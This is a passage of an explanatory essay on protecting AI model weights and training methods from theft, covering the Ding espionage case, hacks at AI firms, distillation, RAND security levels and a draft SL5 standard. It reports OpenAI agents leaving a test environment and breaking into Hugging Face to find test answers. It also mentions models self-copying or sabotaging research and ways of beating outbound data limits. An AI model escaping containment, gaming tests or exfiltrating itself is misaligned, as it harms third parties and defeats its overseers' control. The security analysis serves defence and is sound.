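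Google caught Ding only after he began uploading files again on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him within a week. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not search his older activity until about 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The search turned up more than 500 files. Investigators also found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while he was in China.

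Google restricted these designs to staff whose jobs involved them and logged transfers out of its network. Its staff had no reason to look for a theft for 19 months, but once they did, these measures let them reconstruct it quickly.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists stolen designs for Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but no model weights.

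In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret verdict, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But in August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Chhabria threw out all seven of those counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

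Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to hand over the secrets. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

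On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentence was light, though according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort".

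MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, while the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, although prosecutors had alleged that Ding promised one of its affiliates a 7% stake in return for funding. In Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements come from its own research and have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

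Nobody has shown publicly that the files helped anyone build anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. Ding planned to run the new project himself, as Khan had done in Pakistan, and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. FBI agents arrived with a search warrant the day before the flight.

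Foreign state companies have also been hard to prosecute. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, in July 2026. In 2014 a jury had convicted a Californian engineer, Walter Liew, of selling Pangang companies DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The case against the group led to long arguments over whether a foreign state's company can face criminal charges in the United States.

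### Unauthorised access at AI companies

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. But a staff forum is a good place to find algorithmic insights.

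OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the FBI (Fortune, 2024), and the public found out only in July 2024. The company did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government, but it has not published its evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of its managers, sent the board a memo saying that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and said the memo was not the reason.

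In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because it could help people carry out dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They had been using the model for about two weeks, reportedly not for hacking, when Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. The group could query the model, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights.

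OpenAI also pays outside researchers to report security flaws. In 2026 a team from the start-up Hacktron AI got into an employee's ChatGPT account and from there reached the company's internal code. According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, this took an AI agent a few days and the researchers a few hours. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, after an earlier Claude model had failed to produce a working attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid the researchers $6,500. The test was authorised, so it was not theft, but a thief might have found the same route.

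*How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Between those dates, Hugging Face could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign state.

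### Criminals and extortion

Criminals often make money from research by locking its owners out of it. In June 2020 a gang used ransomware to scramble files on servers at the medical school of the University of California, San Francisco, and demanded money to unlock them. The university paid about $1.14 million to recover its data. It said its COVID-19 research was unaffected but that some of the locked files were important to other academic work.

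Good backups help against this kind of attack, so many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. In March 2020 the Maze group attacked Hammersmith Medicines Research, a London company that tests new drugs on volunteers. The company restored its systems and refused to pay, and Maze published personal records of former volunteers.

Laboratories usually learn quickly that an extortionist has stolen their data, because the extortionist has to contact them to get paid. Spies don't have to make contact, so the public record is probably more complete for extortion than for espionage, though it leaves out victims who pay without disclosing the theft.

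Criminals can also use technical secrets for extortion. In February 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole employee passwords and confidential information from Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. The gang claimed to have a terabyte of data and demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. In 2023 a London jury found that two English teenagers had taken part in the gang's attacks.

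Some hackers work for a government and also sell to private customers. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine people connected with Iran's Mabna Institute with breaking into professors' accounts at 144 American universities and 176 foreign ones. None of the nine has stood trial, but prosecutors alleged that the group stole 31.5 terabytes of academic data and other material, much of it for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and sold stolen research and library access through two websites.

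A ransom demand does little to rule out a state's involvement. Li and Dong, the men accused of probing vaccine companies, allegedly hacked for their own profit as well as for the Chinese state. Prosecutors said they threatened in one case to publish a victim's source code unless it paid them in cryptocurrency. In 2024 prosecutors also accused a North Korean state hacker of extorting American hospitals and using the proceeds to spy on defence companies and NASA.

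### Distillation

A company can learn a good deal from a rival's model by asking it questions. In distillation, developers send many prompts to one model, the teacher, save its answers, and adjust the weights of another model, the student, until it tends to answer the same way.

Developers who own the teacher can also see how likely it thought each possible next word was. They then train the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

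−Σ q(w) log p(w)

Here q(w) is the probability the teacher gives to the word w, p(w) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers every possible word. The formula's value is smallest when the two models' probabilities match. Customers of a commercial chatbot normally see only the words it produces, so they learn less from each answer.

AI companies regularly distil their own models. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it also published smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. Even a small set of answers can visibly change how a model behaves. In 2023 Stanford researchers taught the smallest version of LLaMA to follow instructions using 52,000 examples, which they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500.

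AI companies object when competitors do this to their models in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

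Google reported the same month that someone had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 prompts designed to reveal how it reasons. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

None of the three Chinese companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. In 2025, when Nature published their work on R1, DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI. They said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model contained some of those models' output.

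Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures, because it has not published the account records or the conversations. They also can't tell from the totals how many answers the companies used for training. DeepSeek could have used some of its 150,000 exchanges to compare Claude with its own models, but MiniMax's 13 million would be about sixteen times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Critics pointed out that AI companies had trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

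Someone who steals a model's weights has the original and can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot cut them off. Distilling the model produces only an imitation, and requires a reasonably good student model and money for training. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that imitations of ChatGPT picked up its confident style but much less of its factual knowledge. DeepSeek's smaller models did better at mathematics and programming, so reasoning learned from worked examples may transfer more easily than factual knowledge.

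A developer can defend against this by watching for suspicious patterns in customers' questions and closing the accounts involved, but securing the weights more tightly would not help.

### Thefts missing from the record

Google searched Ding's old files because he had promoted his company in public, at an investor conference. A thief who kept quiet might have got away with it. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 records of security tests gave some incidental evidence of how often victims notice an intruder. The review found that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them. Three organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and most leading AI companies probably watch their networks more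 closely than these three did.

A company that discovers a theft may keep it from the public, as OpenAI did in 2023. Disclosure can worry customers and investors, and may reveal to the thief what the company knows. Intelligence agencies may also withhold what they learn, because publishing it could expose their sources.

Companies and agencies have other reasons to emphasise the threat. Anthropic used its distillation accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors. After Ding's trial the Justice Department announced that he had stolen "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China", a claim the judge later found unproven. Outsiders should look for the evidence behind an attribution before relying on it, though these motives don't mean the thefts were invented.

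People have taken or leaked the weights of less advanced models. In 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models soon appeared online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. LLaMA's developer had also shared the model's weights with outsiders before they leaked in 2023.

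As of early December 2026, no developer, government or court had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. There may have been no such theft, but one could also have gone unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a developer would have little reason to suspect anything if a government ran the stolen weights only on its own secure computers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes security assessments that found OpenAI and Anthropic still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

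## What would it take to keep a state from stealing an AI model or method?

Whether an AI company is secure depends on who is trying to break in. Strong passwords may stop a teenager but not an intelligence service, and the measures that might stop an intelligence service would leave most businesses barely able to operate. The usual scale for comparing security measures with attackers comes from RAND, an American research organisation.

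### Five attackers and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Time spent | Budget |
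|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One capable professional hacker | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts with a state's resources | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND placed insiders at SL3 alongside criminal gangs because insiders have access that gangs lack, and it judged that stopping either takes about the same investment. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets.

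The definitions are more tentative at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND also listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. The methods include guessing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery and taking over the building by military force. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (least feasible) to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals has little reason to guard against them.

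A strong defence against one kind of attack does little against another. A company can encrypt its main copy of a model perfectly and still lose the model through a forgotten second copy. RAND's lower levels therefore start with good basic security everywhere and a small number of closely watched copies. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where customers are using the model.

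The number of independent layers of protection also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, two layers would fail together once in 100 attempts and eight once in 100 million. But real layers share weaknesses. One administrator may have the keys to several layers, and all of them may depend on the same flawed chip.

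The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed sharply about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or impractical. RAND's scores roughly represent the middle of these opinions. Its researchers warned that the scores may understate the threat, because most of the advanced attacks known to their government contacts never became public.

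RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its assessment assumed that the attacker was a foreign government working in secret. A company would have much more trouble protecting its weights from its own country's intelligence services if they were willing to use the state's powers against it. The Extropians had this kind of adversary in mind.

### Why methods are harder to protect than models

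Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to algorithmic insights. It drew on 20 experts' advice and listed 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the earlier report. Six were new, including questioning employees without their realising it, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A glance at a screen may be enough to learn how a new training method works, though it is of little use for stealing a model file of several terabytes.

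A company can keep all its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who use them. Some insights are long and complicated, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but an insight's value depends little on its length. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is short enough to give away in a casual conversation.

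The experts therefore worried more about people than about computers. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. AI tools can also leak information. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show one team a technique that another team is supposed to keep to itself.

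Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main defence. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, code names and checks on information passing between groups. At the fourth, encryption separates the groups' files, so a spy in one group cannot read another's work even with an administrator's privileges. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

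Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who all know its ten valuable methods. One disloyal researcher could give away all ten. Dividing the staff into ten groups, each knowing one method, would limit that person to giving away one, though it wouldn't change the chance that somebody talks.

Compartmentalization works less well if a method is valuable only in combination with others, because somebody has to understand the combination. AI researchers often need to combine work on data, model design and training, and strict compartments would prevent the conversations this requires. Den Otter conceded in 1998 that some small group must have full access, and no security level removes the need for such a group.

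A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to someone with the engineers and computing power to train a model. A rival with both may still prefer the method, because it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2, if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

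### A design for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how AI companies could reach SL5, the top security level. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. The standard is designed for RAND's strongest category of attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

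The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It is mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

In this design, the company does its research on a network with no outside connections. The network contains smaller, more isolated areas called weight enclaves, and only computers in an enclave can use the protected weights directly. Programmers cannot try out code in an enclave, because every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run there. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff who need to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows must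 carry it on encrypted drives.

The buildings follow American government standards for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and guards control entry through pairs of interlocking doors. Racks of computers that handle protected weights stand inside metal enclosures, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy could record. The standard requires the shielding to reduce the power of those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

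Staff fall into five grades by what they can access. Those in the highest grade are interviewed and closely monitored, and face limits on the jobs they can take later. At least two of them must be present whenever anyone enters the protected area, and two people must approve important operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems, and they treat such models as a new kind of insider.

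A state could also get in through the equipment a company buys. Under the draft, companies should check suppliers and their subcontractors, inspect samples of hardware and buy from several manufacturers where they can. Data sent over encrypted links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data. Chip makers have to include some of the protections before they finalise a design, which is one reason to start years ahead.

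Data from outside could also contain hidden attacks, such as training examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening all incoming data in a separate area, but admit that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably.

They also don't know whether private background checks can be good enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can withstand the attacker they assume. If no link can, a company may be unable to train one model across several sites. They haven't settled how to vet foreign staff or who should certify the buildings, although under the current draft a company would approve its own.

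### How quickly could a model get out?

Thiergart and colleagues leave the outbound limit for each company to set, but the idea behind it is simple. Hardware at the edge of the enclave allows only a certain amount of data out each day, whoever is sending it and whether or not anyone has noticed a break-in. The shortest time a theft can take is:

days needed = size of the file ÷ daily limit

Stealing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days, or almost three years. By then, its developer would probably have replaced it several times.

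A page describing a method is about 3,000 bytes, which would take roughly a quarter of a second to send out under the same limit. Even a program of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters each, would take about three minutes. The limit protects weights because they are large, so it can do almost nothing to protect a short idea.

The 1,000-day estimate also depends on the thief wanting the whole file. Engineers routinely store a model's numbers less precisely to make it smaller, often with only a modest loss of quality. A thief who could shrink the file to a quarter of its size would need 250 days. If the thief controlled four enclaves that held the same model, each could send a different quarter of the smaller file, and the time would fall to about two months. A company would have to account for such cases when setting its limit.

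A thief might also take enough of the model's answers to distil it. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples to distil R1. At 10,000 characters each, they would total eight gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in eight days at a gigabyte a day. The task force therefore treats a protected model's outputs as something to guard too.

A limit of one gigabyte a day, or around 170 million words of plain text, is generous for a research team but far too low for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in the middle of 2025. If each answer were 300 words long, the replies would come to 4.5 terabytes a day, and under a limit that high a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in less than six hours. In practice a company would spread this traffic over many sites, each with its own lower limit, but every extra site holds another copy of the weights.

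RAND's experts had already disagreed about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt that work. Both groups could be right about different companies, because the effects depend so much on how much a model has to send out.

### Where AI companies stand

AI companies publish little about their security, partly because the details would help attackers. Most of what they publish describes individual measures. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that access to its research models' weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security measures to protect its newest model, including early limits on outgoing data. It did not claim that the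 measures would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, or a sophisticated insider.

Google DeepMind was once unusually frank about its own security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI manager who had warned its board about foreign spies, pointed out in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that Google placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Only level 4 offered any chance against a determined effort by the most capable states. Google's 2025 framework instead used RAND's levels to recommend how secure AI developers should be when their models have particular abilities, but these recommendations don't show which level Google itself has reached.

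Outside assessments are not very precise either. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun SL4 and others were much lower. Her estimate was informal, but she was well placed to make it as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force. Aschenbrenner had earlier compared the companies' security to that of "random tech startups". His essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without offering evidence, that China was downloading all the American laboratories' research and code every night.

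More recent evidence suggests that the companies have improved but remain well short of the highest level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought in 2026 that most leading developers might already have many of the measures for the lowest two levels of insight security. The 2026 assessments reported by the Financial Times still found OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to advanced states. Security chiefs from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that neither company had that level of protection yet.

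### When software does the hacking

RAND's scale measures attackers by the number of skilled people they employ. An AI system that can do some of those people's work lets a small group attack like a larger one. A gang could then move from the second class to the third, and a company's defences could become inadequate without getting any weaker.

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Thiergart called this a new milestone. But when Heelan tested the model on a flaw he already knew about, it found the flaw in only eight of 100 attempts and raised 28 false alarms.

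The evidence from 2026 is stronger. Hacktron AI's authorised break-in at OpenAI took an AI agent a few days and the researchers a few hours, after an older model had failed. The people and time required put the operation in RAND's second class. However, Hacktron's staff were skilled, and reaching OpenAI's code doesn't show that they could have copied its model weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that an AI system can also attack when nobody has told it to. The SL5 standard has to guard against the same behaviour inside a company's own network, where an agent would start with more access than any outsider.

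Defenders can use the same abilities. A company has its own source code, so it can search for flaws and fix them before it releases a program. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 specialists ranked research on using AI to write safer code fifth among the field's priorities.

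This advantage depends on how quickly defenders act. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave selected organisations a chance to fix flaws before others had a similar tool, but outsiders reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. Defenders also have to install fixes on every computer. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, that began with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

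AI will probably help defenders most against the digital attacks on RAND's list, since it can search code for flaws faster than people can. It does much less to stop a researcher from talking too freely at a conference. As removing software flaws becomes cheaper for companies, spies may well put more effort into recruiting employees.

### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can protect the most advanced AI. In Situational Awareness, he cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect a top model's weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its first priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

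A government can legally investigate its employees more deeply than a company can, and can threaten them with prison for leaking. It can also put soldiers around a data centre and use the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA), which itself breaks into other countries' systems. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in secure government-style rooms, with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs.

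Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI risk, reached similar conclusions about the threat in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, interviewed AI researchers, intelligence officials and former special-forces soldiers. They argued that a national project would need security from the start, because existing data centres would be hard to secure later. They also wanted controls on the project's leaders. Much of their evidence came from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

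A less drastic option is for governments to help while companies keep running the research. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues favoured measures such as sharing secret intelligence about threats, vetting staff and paying for protection that no company could justify commercially. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations. RAND and the SL5 Task Force also expect that the top level of security may need government help, but neither concludes that a government must own the project.

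Thiergart objects that ordinary government methods would not suit AI research. American security clearances take too long, she says, and the strict compartments used in secret programmes would slow researchers too much. Many engineers are foreign citizens, and few want to move to the desert. She would adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary.

A single national project would also give foreign agencies one obvious target. Today a spy has to guess which company will make the next important discovery. If the government brought together the best researchers and all their results, a spy who got inside would have access to much more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an openly announced race for superintelligence would alarm China and might provoke sabotage.

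### What state agencies have lost

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own security record is imperfect. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took secret files and gave some of them to journalists. A committee of the House of Representatives later put the total he took at about 1.5 million documents. The NSA responded by requiring two people for certain work on its systems, a rule that the SL5 draft also includes.

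Three years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. In 2017, other attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, which locked files on about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. NotPetya followed a few weeks later, used the same tool and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for a state AI project, because the NSA lost control of tools it had made itself and strangers used them within weeks.

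In 2016 investigators also found about 50 terabytes of data at the home and in the car of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor. He had been taking material home for about two decades, and prosecutors never charged him with giving any of it to anyone. A limit on network traffic would not have stopped him, because he carried the files out of the building. The SL5 draft's staff monitoring and two-person rule are meant for such cases, but they would have to work every day for years.

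In 2016, the CIA lost as much as 34 terabytes of data on its own hacking tools. It learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks started publishing the material. In an internal review, the agency admitted that it might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet. Former CIA programmer Joshua Schulte received a 40-year prison sentence in 2024, mostly for this leak.

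In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on government employees, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. Officials privately blamed China. Applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use so that investigators could judge whether a spy might blackmail or bribe them. A foreign intelligence service could use the same answers to choose whom to approach. Any public or private AI project that vets its staff thoroughly will create similar files and have to protect them.

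These cases don't show that companies would do better. State agencies guard far more secrets than an AI company does, against more attackers, and the secrets they have kept don't appear in the record. Many of their leaks also came through contractors, and a government AI project would have to rely on private firms for its chips, buildings and software. Private firms can sometimes keep small secrets well. Aschenbrenner himself gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. These firms seem to keep most of their methods secret, though they have probably not faced a state intelligence service's full effort.

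### What security costs

Security takes time away from research. Aschenbrenner argues that even if it slowed American laboratories by 10%, they would be better off keeping their lead than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He thinks each company avoids the slowdown because its domestic competitors might not accept it too.

The argument depends on how large the slowdown is and how fast the rival can go without stealing. Suppose an unprotected laboratory makes one unit of progress a year. With perfect security it makes *s* units, while the rival makes *r* units by its own efforts. If they start level, the laboratory's lead after *t* years is:

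lead = (s − r) × t

With *s* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the laboratory is 0.9 units ahead after three years. Without security it would have no lead, because the rival would have copied everything. If the security measures slowed research by 40%, *s* would also be 0.6 and the lead would disappear. In 1999 John Clark guessed, without support, that secrecy slows a project by about 30%, which would leave a lead of only 0.3 units. Nobody has measured the slowdown for an AI company at SL4 or SL5, and no real security is perfect, so the 10% is an assumption, and much of Aschenbrenner's case depends on it.

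The rules would also affect who is willing to work on the project. The highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Los Alamos imposed similar conditions during the Second World War, but an AI engineer today can usually take a well-paid job with a competitor. Excluding foreigners would make vetting easier, but the project would lose many of its best people. The Manhattan Project accepted Fuchs partly because it needed physicists, and a modern project would face the same choice between security and talent.

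According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides generally did not deny the need for strong security or these costs. They disagreed about whether a particular secret was worth the trouble of protecting. This seems right, and it suggests protecting a few methods very strictly instead of putting the whole company under the same rules.

### If no defence is certain

Some of RAND's experts would say that all this effort can only delay a determined state. Even a small chance of theft each year adds up. If a state had an independent 5% chance of stealing a model's weights each year, its chance over five years would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With three such states acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeded in those five years would be about 54%. Aschenbrenner's expert spoke of getting the chance below 10%, but only for China, and didn't specify a period.

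Delaying a theft can still be enough. If a training method will be common knowledge in a year, a company needs to protect it only until then. Weights also lose value as newer models overtake them. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would remain dangerous after its developer had replaced it, so a three-year delay would protect the company's lead but not the public.

The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues put a national strategy of deterrence first, ahead of any technical defence. They wanted clear government policies that would discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems. But deterrence requires detecting a theft and identifying who did it.

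## Can cryptography protect a project that cannot hide?

A thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key, so encryption can protect a project even when nobody notices the theft. In 1999 the Extropians hoped PGP would let a scattered group build an AI in private. But PGP only protects messages sent between computers, and an AI project also has to protect the computers, the people who use them and the calculations.

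### What PGP leaves exposed

A PGP user has two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. An eavesdropper cannot read the message's text, but can see the addresses of the sender and recipient, the time, the size and usually the subject line. If twenty programmers send each other large files every evening, an eavesdropper can tell from these details that a group is at work and roughly who belongs to it.

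The 1999 proposal was for *anonymous* PGP, which also needs a relay to remove the sender's address. The best-known early relay was anon.penet.fi in Finland, whose operator, Johan Helsingius, kept a list matching pseudonyms to real addresses. In 1995 Finnish police made him identify a user after a complaint from the Church of Scientology, and he closed the service the following year. Later systems pass each message through several relays, so no single operator knows both the sender and the recipient. Someone who watches the traffic at both ends may still be able to match messages by their timing and size.

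The police can also get around encryption at the user's own computer. In 1999 the FBI found a PGP-encrypted file while investigating Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected New Jersey bookmaker. Agents recorded what he typed until they had his password, so they didn't have to break the encryption. PGP users often keep the same key for years, and anyone who obtains it can read whatever old messages to that user they have saved. Newer programs such as Signal keep changing their keys and deleting the old ones, so a stolen key exposes fewer messages.

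Encryption can't protect a project from a member who changes sides. In 2011 the FBI identified Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec, reportedly because he had once gone online without hiding his IP address. He cooperated for months while still chatting with the other members, and police arrested several of them in March 2012. Jeff Davis had worried about this kind of slip-up in 1999, and Yudkowsky had planned for informants. Governments can also demand keys openly. In Britain, people who refuse to hand over a key can go to prison for up to two years, or five in national security cases.

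### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it, so a project that rents servers or borrows volunteers' machines has to trust their owners with its data. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer.

Most encryption doesn't allow useful computation on encrypted data. Schneier's *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* gives the example of doubling a message encrypted with AES, a standard method. Decrypting the result gives gibberish instead of twice the original.

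A toy version of RSA, an encryption method from 1977, does allow multiplication. The public rule is to cube a number, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. Suppose a customer wants a server to multiply 2 by 4 without learning either number:

- The customer encrypts 2 as 8, and 4 as 31 (because 4³ = 64, which leaves 31).
- The server multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves 17.
- The customer decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder again, which gives 8.

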